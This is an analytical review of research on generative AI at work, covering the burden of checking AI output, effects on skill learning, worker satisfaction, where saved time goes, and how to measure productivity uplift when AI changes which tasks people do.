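*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, found that clinicians using AI scribes had a lighter documentation burden but also a new duty to review, edit and legally sign the AI's drafts. Researchers call this the burden of verification. Checking can be tiring because clinicians have to stay alert for rare mistakes in text that reads well.

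Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the task. Gong and colleagues report that radiologists who used software to detect signs of prostate cancer on scans took 23.1 minutes per case instead of 15.7, with no significant change in load. In a children's emergency department, an AI system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised the average task load from 43 to 57. The scribe replaced work that doctors were already doing, while the warnings gave staff more to deal with.

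None of the 21 studies used a validated scale to measure the effort of checking AI output. This makes the lower load reported with scribes hard to interpret, because a doctor who signs notes without reading them will also report a low load. The UCLA doctors noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", so at least some of them were checking. A future trial could insert a few known errors into the drafts and count how many the doctors catch, as long as it corrected the notes before anyone relied on them. A lower load would be a real gain if doctors still caught as many errors.

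*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners, most with more than five years' experience. Frequent AI users more often reported writing more code and completing more tasks, and 68.6% of them found their workload manageable, compared with 55.3% of the others. Yet 65.2% of frequent users felt mentally and physically exhausted by work, compared with 62.8% of the others. In written comments, developers blamed repeated prompting, checking and correcting, and one described finishing features faster but with a "significantly higher human brain compute load".

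Among frequent users, 84.3% reported no reduction in the time they spent reviewing code. Individual reviews may still have become faster, because a quarter of frequent users were also doing more reviews. Some of the extra effort came from colleagues' AI-written code. A questionnaire that developers fill in after writing their own code would not measure the load on the reviewer.

This survey is weaker evidence than the medical trials because people chose how often to use AI, and those with the most exhausting jobs may have had the most reason to try it. With 415 respondents, a difference of less than roughly ten percentage points between the two groups could plausibly be due to chance, so the survey can't rule out that AI somewhat reduces or increases exhaustion. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption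 in Software Engineering* and also found that the overhead of checking AI output was one of the main challenges. Most teams, they found, have no objective measure of productivity or quality.

### Does less effort now mean less skill later?

People learn many skills by struggling with tasks, so an assistant that removes the struggle may also remove the learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. One group solved problems with GPT-5, which already had the answers, and a control group worked alone. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

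| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group, control | Skipped: AI group, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues removed people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The check removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by giving a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

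In that second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are harmless and answers harmful. The 12% who reported not using it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, which also had no help. Most likely, more able or motivated people were more inclined to ignore the AI, and similar differences may separate those who asked for hints from those who asked for answers.

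These experiments don't show that anyone lost a skill they had before, because the control group had practised on about a dozen more problems than people who copied the answers. Payment also didn't depend on correct answers, so people who had just lost a convenient tool had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect would last a day. They suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone afterwards feels harder. If so, regular AI users may rate the same unaided task as more demanding than they used to, which would make AI look better in before-and-after comparisons of effort.

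Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied skills closer to a real job. In this trial by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library by completing two coding tasks, with or without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group learned less, averaging 50% on a quiz afterwards compared with 67% for the others. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

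The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to check AI-written code. If spotting the tool's errors takes a skilled person, saving effort today could make checking harder or less thorough in a few years. An employer might not care if staff forget how to do something the tool does reliably. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The trial had only 52 people, so each group was small, and again the engineers chose their own approach.

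Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, instead varied the cost of asking an AI for help in a logic-puzzle experiment. People asked more often when a request cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and their scores with it were too high an estimate of what they could do alone. An employer who judges a trainee's ability from AI-assisted work would probably overestimate it too.

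The only evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite student contests. One interpretation is that the elite programmers used AI in addition to practising, while many others used it instead of practising.

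Reduced effort doesn't always reduce learning. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort while practising, but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received personal feedback from editors. Customer-support agents who had followed an AI tool's suggestions also stayed faster when it broke down. In both cases the AI gave people good examples they could copy later, whereas seeing the finished answer to one fraction problem does little to help someone solve the next.

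Firms are unlikely to notice either outcome in their ordinary records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that workplace data on AI use show how people apply existing skills far better than they show whether people are gaining new ones. It adds that controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. An employer could fill some of the gap by occasionally asking staff to do a task without the tool, then recording how well they did and how hard they found it.

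## Are workers more satisfied, and who gets the time saved?

Researchers measure satisfaction separately from effort because easier work doesn't always make a job better. A writer may find her reports less tiring with an AI assistant but miss drafting them herself, or her manager may fill the hours she saves with more reports. The results depend a good deal on how researchers measure satisfaction.

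### Ways to measure satisfaction

Studies usually measure satisfaction by asking people about their job as a whole. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations such as teaching, accounting and software development. Of those who had used AI chatbots at work, 76% said they had saved time, but only 20% said they were more satisfied with their jobs. The share who were more satisfied was 31% among software developers and 13% among journalists. These figures count only improvements, so they leave out people who became less satisfied. A scale that runs from negative to positive would include them.

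Enjoyment of a single task is easy to measure in an experiment, but part of it may be the pleasure of trying something new. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, the extra enjoyment had disappeared two weeks later. To separate novelty from lasting change, researchers have to survey the same people and a control group again after several months.

How people feel while using a tool can also differ from how they feel about their work overall. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, spent eight months observing a 200-person American technology company whose staff had wide access to generative AI. She told Counts, a writer for Berkeley's business school, that employees mentioned momentum and new abilities when describing particular moments of prompting, but that some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back over their work as a whole.

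Another measure is the share of working time that people spend on tasks they find fulfilling. If a nurse's paperwork shrinks and she spends the time saved with patients, the share rises even if her hours and the number of patients she sees stay the same. But AI can also change how fulfilling a task is. Writing a report may be less satisfying when it mostly means checking a draft, and a researcher who asks for only one rating per task will miss that.

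Turnover is a useful measure of satisfaction because it reflects what people do. It fell among new support agents who got the AI tool at the American software company. But people sometimes stay in jobs they dislike when few other employers are hiring.

Economists would often prefer to know how much pay a worker would give up to keep the tool. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) estimated this for other working conditions from the choices that applicants to a national call centre made between job offers. The average applicant would take 20% less pay to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at short notice, and 8% less for the option to work from home. The same method would work for an AI assistant. If half of applicants chose a job at $25 an hour without the assistant and half chose one at $24 with it, the typical applicant would value the assistant at about $1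 an hour, or 4% of pay.

Such choices can poorly predict behaviour in the job market, where people often have to guess the pay. Andresen, Bhuller and Løvgren (2026), in *Pay Beliefs and the Amenity-Pay Tradeoff*, found that people guessed starting salaries in real jobs 18% too low and expected jobs with better conditions to pay more. Someone who would give up 4% of her pay for an AI assistant might therefore apply to a firm that offers one without expecting lower pay.

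### The Bank of Korea survey

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), by two economists at South Korea's central bank, is the most detailed attempt to trace where saved time goes. They surveyed 5,512 employed people aged 15 to 64 between 19 May and 17 June 2025 and weighted the answers to match the national workforce. About 52% had used generative AI for work, and 37% had used it in the previous week. The results on time and output come from the 37%.

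If a survey asks people how much more productive AI has made them, some will think of speed and others of the amount they finish. Suh and Oh asked about the two separately. People first gave their total weekly hours, then the hours they worked excluding breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how much weekly time AI had saved or added on each. Then they estimated their current output, counting their output before AI as 100. A worker who finishes the same number of reports sooner would give a time saving and an output of 100, while one who uses the saved time to write more reports would give an output above 100.

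Working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. It barely changed for roughly half of users, while a few saved more than 20% and some needed more time than before. About 70% of a typical user's saving came from one task.

Time saved and change in output were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.008). In a regression that adjusts for factors such as age and occupation, an extra percentage point of time saved was associated with no extra output (95% interval about −0.3 to +0.3 points). The figure would have been about 1 if people had spent all the saved time producing more at their usual rate. Taken at face value, the answers imply that workers turned at most a third of the time saved into output.

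Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as on-the-job leisure, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work, or about half an hour a week. "Mainly" seems too strong. If people work nine tenths of their time on the job, a 3.8% cut in working time frees about 3.4% of their time at work, and the extra leisure accounts for only 1.3 points of that. Some people may have gone home earlier. Working time fell by 1.4% across all workers, including non-users, so the numbers would fit if the 1.3 points were also an average over all workers, but Suh and Oh give it as the figure for users.

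Users also rated how AI had changed their job satisfaction, from −5 to +5. Each percentage point of time saved went with a rise of 0.039 points, holding output constant, while each 1% rise in output went with a rise of only 0.007 points. So workers seem to value the time more than the extra output, which makes sense if their employers get most of the benefit of the output. But the effect is small, since the average time saving of 3.8% corresponds to about 0.15 points on the 11-point scale. People who like AI may also overestimate how much time it saves them, which would produce the same correlation even if the saved time made nobody happier.

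### Why a fixed workload turns speed into rest

Suh and Oh explain the results with a model in which a worker's wellbeing, $U$, depends on three things:

$$U = u(C,\, L,\, M), \qquad M = \sum_i \omega_i\, \ell_i$$

$C$ is what the worker can buy with her pay, $L$ is leisure, including rest at work, and $M$ is how fulfilling the work is. $M$ is the sum of each task's fulfilment rating, $\omega_i$, multiplied by its share of working time, $\ell_i$. AI makes some tasks faster but adds time for prompting and checking, so a task can end up taking longer.

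Suppose an AI assistant saves a salaried writer two hours a day, and her employer expects four reports. She could spend those hours on a fifth report, but her pay would stay the same, so she will write it only if she would rather write than rest. A freelancer paid $100 per report would earn another $100. Better tools therefore give the freelancer a reason to produce more, but they give the salaried writer hardly any unless she expects a bonus or promotion.

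Fulfilment depends on which tasks AI speeds up. For example, a designer might spend four hours a day sketching, which she rates 4 for fulfilment, and four hours on administration, which she rates 1.

| What AI makes twice as fast | What she does with the two spare hours | Fulfilment ($M$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2.5 |
| Administration | Rests | 3.0 |
| Administration | Sketches more | 3.25 |
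| Sketching | Rests | 2.0 |
| Sketching | Does more administration | 1.75 |

In both rows where the worker rests, a manager who counted finished work would see no change, even though the worker's job became more fulfilling in one row and less fulfilling in the other. In the survey, the share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others.

A later analysis of the same survey, Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026), *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), gives the part about pay some support. Each point of time saved was associated with 1.0 point more output for self-employed people than for employees, and 0.7 points more for professionals than for office workers. The estimate for the comparison group itself, older salaried office workers, was −0.8, though not significantly different from zero. An otherwise similar self-employed person would therefore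 turn only about a quarter of the saved time into output.

Suh and Oh argue that workers use saved time more for rest than for extra output when their hours respond little to pay. But in the later analysis, people whose hours respond more to pay turned less of their saved time into output than the others, by 0.8 points. Perhaps the survey measures that trait badly, but the result is a reason not to treat the explanation as settled.

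### How far to trust the answers

All of these figures are people's own estimates, which vary widely between surveys. *Generative AI cuts work hours by 17% on average* (2026), a news report, describes a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry poll of 3,000 employees, who said AI saved them 17.8% of their hours, or 8.4 hours a week. That percentage is more than four times the central bank's figure for the same country about seven months earlier. Going through the tasks one by one, as Suh and Oh did, probably discourages wild guesses, but it's still hard to put much weight on a difference of a percentage point or two.

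Random errors in people's estimates of time saved also weaken the measured link between time saved and output. If these estimates are mostly noise, the survey could find no link even if everyone who really saved time produced more.

About 36% of users reported that their output had fallen, and 40% of them said this was because they weren't yet used to AI. It's odd for so many people to keep using a tool that makes them produce less. The question was about individual output, so some may have meant that they now have less work to do themselves. If so, an answer of 80 could describe a gain.

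Suh and Oh also missed any output from new tasks, because they asked about output on each of a person's existing tasks and averaged the answers. Someone who used the spare time to take on a new task would still report an output of 100 on the old ones, so her measured output would not rise.

The idle time may not all be rest that people chose. Suh, Oh and Yoon point out that when one step of a job gets faster but approvals don't, the time saved can turn into waiting. That waiting probably does little for workers' wellbeing.

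Finally, people answered only once, so the survey can't show what happens after managers notice the spare time. Only 9.6% of South Korean firms had adopted AI in 2024, so many employees were probably using it on their own initiative, with workloads their employers had set without considering AI. Workers in other countries, or in South Korea two years later, might keep less of the time they save.

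### What workers elsewhere do with the time

The Danish survey seems to show the opposite. Humlum and Vestergaard asked users who had saved time what they did with it, allowing more than one answer. About 85% spent some of it on other tasks and 29% spent more time on the same tasks. Only 7% took more breaks and 6% took more leisure. The time saved, 3% of working hours, was about the same as in South Korea.

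These results may conflict less than they seem to. The Korean question about output could miss time that workers moved to other tasks. The Danish answers also don't show how much time went to each activity, so someone who spent five minutes on another task and rested for twenty could truthfully report both. And people may be reluctant to say in a survey that they rest on paid time, whereas Suh and Oh could calculate rest from the hours people reported.

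Humlum and Vestergaard also checked official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users' earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workers therefore did not gain higher pay or shorter official hours. They may have used the time saved to do more work for their employer or to rest, or they may have saved less time than people believed.

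Workers also lose some of the saved time to rework. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports a survey of 3,200 business leaders for Workday, a business software company, in which employees lost nearly 40% of the time they saved this way. Fortune (2026) describes research by Zoom, which sells AI tools for meetings, and says that workers were quietly taking time back for themselves. Both reports are weak evidence because the companies have products to sell, but they suggest that a survey about saved time should ask about corrections as well as breaks.

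### Does AI take the enjoyable part or the dull part?

In the model, much depends on which tasks AI speeds up, and these may not be the ones workers want it to speed up. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks from their own occupations. Using recent patents to judge which tasks were most exposed to AI, they found that workers linked those tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed tasks involved more contact with other people.

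In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used ratings from the same workers to find out which tasks they would like to hand over to AI. The workers rated how far each task felt pointless, unnecessary or done only for appearances. For a task rated one standard deviation more pointless, their desire for AI to do all of it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. They rated processing loan applications as fairly pointless, but not planning fundraising events.

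Workers want AI to do the dull tasks, but it may be at least as good at the enjoyable ones. Patents are only a rough guide because they show what inventors have worked on, not what people use. A designer who could have AI sketch for her may choose not to. The Korean survey comes closer to actual use, and its mixed results suggest that the answer depends on the job.

### When the workload rises instead

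At the company that Ye observed with Berkeley professor Aruna Ranganathan, employees filled the time they saved with more work. They took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues, sent prompts over lunch or in the evening, and kept several pieces of work going at once. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes the researchers' account of employees reviving long-postponed tasks because AI could work on them in the background. Often nobody had asked them to do this. Ye worries that managers come to expect the extra output, and that tired people then make more mistakes. The study covers one firm in an industry full of AI enthusiasts and has no comparison group, so it can show how work intensifies but not how often this happens.

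In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern nationally, using one-day time diaries completed by about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector between 2004 and 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, working time rose more in occupations more exposed to it. The increase was 3.75 hours a week larger for an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure than for one at the 25th. People in AI-exposed occupations also had less leisure, and their job satisfaction fell because of worse work-life balance.

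This is hard to reconcile with the Danish records, where an effect of even 45 minutes a week would have been visible. The diaries include evening work at home, which official records may miss. But 3.75 hours is a large increase to attribute to a technology that many people had barely tried by the end of 2023, and the diaries don't record who used it. Other changes in office jobs after the pandemic may account for part of the rise.

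Jiang and colleagues also found that hours rose most where workers had little bargaining power, and where firms faced strong competition and had to pass gains on to customers. That fits the Korean model, in which workers keep the time they save only as long as nobody can raise the target.

### Does rest belong in a productivity measure?

Time saved arguably counts as a productivity gain even if workers spend it resting, because productivity depends on how much work a given output requires. A Korean user who produces the same output in 3.8% less working time is about 4% more productive per hour actually worked. Economists could also treat time spent resting as a non-cash pay rise. At the normal wage, rest equal to 1.3% of paid time is worth about 1.3% of pay, though probably less in practice, since most people would rather have the half hour at home.

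The opposite answer is that an employee's rest belongs in a measure of welfare, because employers and customers can't use it. If rest counted as output, a firm whose staff had nothing to do would look as productive as a busy one. A combined figure would also have to assign a value to the strain that the employees in Ye's study described, or more output from exhausted people would look like a pure gain. Suh and Oh lean this way, treating rest and fulfilling work as benefits to workers that standard productivity figures miss. They don't try to add these benefits to output.

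The second answer seems better for most purposes, as long as someone measures workers' welfare. A firm could report output per paid hour and output per hour actually worked, alongside satisfaction ratings. If output rises per hour worked but not per paid hour, people are probably resting or waiting, and asking them which would settle it. Anonymous surveys are a better way to measure hours actually worked than software that tracks activity. Jiang and colleagues found that when work moved online in 2020, hours rose more in the jobs most exposed to AI monitoring, so tracking could reduce the rest it was meant to measure.

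## How should new tasks be counted when AI widens what a worker can do?

In their Korean survey, Suh and Oh asked people how much they produced on the tasks they already had, so new tasks weren't counted. Counting them requires a common unit, because a data analysis can't be added directly to three reports. Time is the obvious choice. A researcher can ask how long a day's work would have taken without AI and divide that by how long it took with AI. The result is an uplift, the factor by which AI raises speed or value. It can vary a lot depending on whether the researcher uses the tasks people did before they had AI or the tasks they do now.

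### Three measures of the same day

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define three kinds of uplift. Both are economists at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Uplift on old tasks is the time people's pre-AI work took without AI, divided by the time the same work takes with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they choose once AI is available, which usually includes plenty of familiar tasks. Uplift in value compares what the two sets of work are worth:

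$$\text{old} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad \text{new} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j} \qquad \text{value} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}$$

Here $t_j$ is the hours one unit of task $j$ takes, $x_j$ is how many units the person does, and $u$ is the value of the whole mix. A 0 means before AI and a 1 means after.

A companion note from METR illustrates the measures with a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests, which are code changes submitted for colleagues to review. She finishes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

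Her old tasks took eight hours and would take six with AI, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks took eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 50%. To find the uplift in value, METR assumes that a day is worth the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so a day with eight pull requests and no documents is worth nothing. The value of her day rises 41%, from √16, or 4, to √32, or about 5.66.

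The 41% figure has to lie between the other two. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and done five and a third of each task in eight hours, which would be worth 33% more than before. She chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least as much. The upper limit comes from her choice without AI. In eight hours, she could have done two thirds of her new day's work, or about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests, worth 3.77. She preferred four of each, worth 4. Her new day is worth one and a half times 3.77, so it can't be worth more than one and a half times 4, which is 50% more than before.

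Economists have known an equivalent result about consumer prices since A. A. Konüs's 1924 work on the cost of living. Shoppers buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap. A price index based on their old basket ignores this shift and comes out too high, one based on their new basket comes out too low, and the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. In the engineer's case, hours correspond to money and time per task corresponds to price.

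The AI speed-up is larger in METR's second example. A document takes one hour both before and after AI, while the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one. In a day, the engineer can complete four documents and 0.8 of a pull request before AI, and four of each after.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
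| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The old tasks now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, and the new ones would have taken 24 hours without AI. Either time measure is a fair guide to value when AI has a modest effect, but when the effect is large, the two differ so much that a researcher needs to say which one the study used.

### When the ordering breaks down

The result depends on the engineer choosing her tasks well. Suppose she wrongly believes that AI has made her faster at documents, so she spends her eight hours writing six documents and four pull requests. Without AI that would have taken ten hours, so her uplift on new tasks is 25%. The value of her day is √24, or about 4.9, which is 22% more than before. Both figures are now below the 33% uplift on old tasks. METR lists other reasons why people's choices may not reflect current value, such as wanting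 to learn a tool that will be useful later. It also notes that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

The other main assumption is that value scales in proportion, so twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's economists for their assumptions about utility functions, the formulas that turn a mix of tasks into value. The economists acknowledged simplifying but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

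*Formal Uplift* supports that answer to some extent. It derives the same ordering from a formula in which each extra unit of a task can be worth less than the last, and it measures the gain in hours of free time instead of as a ratio. But the criticism matters if value means profit. Suppose the engineer's work has diminishing returns for her employer, so that four times as much of everything brings in only twice the profit. She would choose the same tasks, and she would still need 11.3 hours without AI to match her day with it, 41% more than eight. But her employer's profit from the day would rise by only 19%, which is less than the uplift on old tasks. Researchers who report a gain in value should therefore say whether they mean money or equivalent working time.

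### Cadillac tasks

AI can make a task so easy that people start doing it although they would never have done it by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", after the luxury car. If a Cadillac came to cost as much as a Toyota, a Toyota driver who switched would be better off, but by less than the old price difference, because she was never willing to pay that much extra for a Cadillac.

One of the two economists began making apps for his own use when a Claude model could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier AI tools had made app-building easier, but not easy enough for him to bother. He and his co-author think the gain in value is modest because he had hardly built any apps before, even though doing months of work in minutes can feel like an enormous gain in productivity.

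For a single task, measured in hours of the person's time, their formula puts the gain within these limits:

$$(t^0 - t^1)\,x^0 \;\le\; \text{gain} \;\le\; (t^0 - t^1)\,x^1$$

Suppose an app takes 200 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and a worker who used to build none now builds five a year. The lower limit on his gain is zero, because he built none before AI ($x^0 = 0$). The upper limit is 199 times five, or 995 hours. Suppose also that an earlier tool had cut the time to 20 hours and he still built none. Each app is then worth less than 20 hours to him, so his gain is under 95 hours. If building an app by hand took 2,000 hours instead of 200, the time saved would be about ten times as large, but his gain would still be under 95 hours. Time saved on Cadillac tasks can therefore overstate their value without limit.

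The same thing can happen with routine office work. In an earlier draft of *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours without it. He seems to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but without ChatGPT he would not have spent eight hours a day on them. The draft compares AI to an invention that cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who then spends 1% of her income on gold objects would have needed her whole income to buy them at the old price, so her income appears to have doubled, but she has mostly just replaced steel and bronze objects with gold ones.

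Software development gives some idea of how much Cadillac tasks might matter. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that if researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and coding and other work combine as in METR's engineer example, eight times the code would multiply the value of their work by √8, or about 2.8.

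Kwa warns that some of the code may be barely useful. Examples at METR include a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check. If half of the new code were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the eightfold rise would count as a 4.4-fold rise, and the gain in value would be 2.1 times. Barely useful code is still worth something, because people choose to spend time on it instead of on other work. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, although others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

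### What a count of old tasks leaves out

A firm that reacted by counting only the old tasks would make the opposite mistake of valuing every new task at zero. In METR's second example, the old-task figure of 67% is little more than half of the 124% gain in value. The shortfall can be worse for people who couldn't do a task before. A charity worker who speaks no Polish may now be able to translate leaflets for Polish clients with AI, after checking with a native speaker. She would have had to learn Polish to translate them herself, so we can infer almost nothing about the leaflets' value from the fact that she never did.

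Knowing when a worker started doing a task, as well as how long it would have taken her before, can narrow the range of possible gains. Suppose a task took 20 hours by hand, eight with last year's tool and one with this year's. A worker who started doing it last year values it at between eight and 20 hours of her time, so she now gains between seven and 19 hours each time she does it. A worker who started only this year values it at between one and eight hours, so she gains at most seven. Comparing this year's tool with working by hand would give a saving of 19 hours for both.

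How much the old list misses also depends on how easily the work that AI speeds up can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$. If $s$ is the share of time a task took before AI and $\beta$ is how many times faster AI makes it, Cunningham's draft gives the change in total output as

$$\frac{y'}{y} = \left((1-s) + s\,\beta^{\,\varepsilon-1}\right)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

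Suppose AI makes a task five times as fast and the task takes 10% of working time. The estimated productivity gain depends heavily on whether that 10% is the task's share of time before or after AI.

| How easily the task replaces other work | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($\varepsilon = 0$) | 8.7% | 40% |
| Moderately, so its share of time stays the same ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
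| Easily ($\varepsilon = 2$) | 40% | 8.7% |

When AI makes a task five times as fast and workers now spend 10% of their time on it, the saving depends on how easily the task replaces other work. If it can't replace other work, it must have taken more than a third of their time before, so the saving is large. If it easily replaces other work, it must have taken only about 2%, and most of the work they now do on it is new and of less value. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by surveying current users about how much of their time goes on AI-assisted work.

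Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up tasks he wouldn't otherwise do, such as fact-checking and making charts, so his real gain is well short of double. But the same formula implies that a firm using pre-AI shares will underestimate the gain whenever AI-assisted work easily replaces other work. Firms are likely to make both errors, overestimating or underestimating the gain depending on when they measure.

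### Is the 17% estimate too high or too low?

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory tried to estimate the productivity gain from AI for the whole American economy. For each of 100,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot, they had Claude estimate how long a competent professional would need for the work without AI and how long the user had actually spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that time by about 80%.

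They then matched the conversations to O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each American occupation. They weighted each task by the share of the occupation's time it takes, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of total wages. They assumed no improvement on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. They estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for ten years, assuming that everyone adopts it within that time and that it doesn't improve.

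METR summarises the calculation more simply. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and the combined gain is

$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.177$$

which METR gives as roughly 17%. The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, by which a small improvement in one task raises total output by that improvement times the task's share of costs. For a large improvement such as a fivefold speed-up, the logarithm is right only if people go on spending the same share of their time on the task. With an 11% share that doesn't change, the uplift on old tasks would be about 10% and the uplift on new tasks 44%, so Tamkin and McCrory's figure lies between them, as it should. The share matters as much as the speed. Cunningham's earlier draft had put it at 25%, which would give 40% by the same formula.

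METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, even though O*NET describes jobs as they were before AI and the estimate therefore misses some of the benefit of switching to tasks that AI does well. The reason is that a single O*NET task covers many pieces of work that AI speeds up by different amounts. Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week preparing documents, with one hour spent turning notes into memos and nine spent on documents that AI can't help with. AI makes the memos five times as fast. She asks Claude for many more memos, drops some of the other documents and still spends ten hours a week on documents. Her conversations show a fivefold speed-up on "preparing documents", but her old week's work would still take 9.2 hours with AI, an uplift of 9%.

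Windfall Trust's newsletter finds this unconvincing. It says that chatbots can do METR's examples, translation and writing, from start to finish, and that O*NET's tasks are already narrow. That seems fair for translation, but less persuasive for the O*NET task METR cites for writing memos, which also covers invoices, financial statements and letters, and involves word-processing, spreadsheet and database software. A chatbot in 2025 was unlikely to speed all of that up fivefold.

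Anthropic recognises two other reasons why its figure could be too high. People probably use Claude for the jobs where they expect it to help most, and the conversations don't include the time they spend checking and finishing the work. The article lists randomised trials that found smaller time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which people took longer with AI. On 1,000 real software tasks, Claude's time estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.44, against 0.50 for developers' own estimates. Claude also tended to overestimate how long short tasks take, which would exaggerate the time saved on them.

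The figure could also be too low, because models have improved since November 2025 and tasks absent from the conversations may benefit too. Still, Anthropic (2026) then used a later sample of conversations to look at how often Claude succeeds, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that allowing for failures, which were more common on complex work, roughly halved the forecast. METR notes that the 2026 report also tries different elasticities of substitution but still assumes that AI speeds up everything within an O*NET task equally. Timing a random sample of tasks within each group, including ones people don't usually give to a chatbot, would do more to settle the disagreement than another large sample of conversations.

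### Does AI widen the range of work people do?

Most of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise (Anthropic, 2025). Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so about 16% of everything they did may have been new.

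They also reported being 50% more productive, or producing 150 units of work for every 100 before. If the 16% is a share of output, 24 of those 150 units are new work and 126 are work they would have done anyway. Counting only the old tasks would then show a gain of 26% instead of 50%. This is a rough estimate, because the survey didn't define what a share of "work" meant, and some of the new work may be worth much less than the old.

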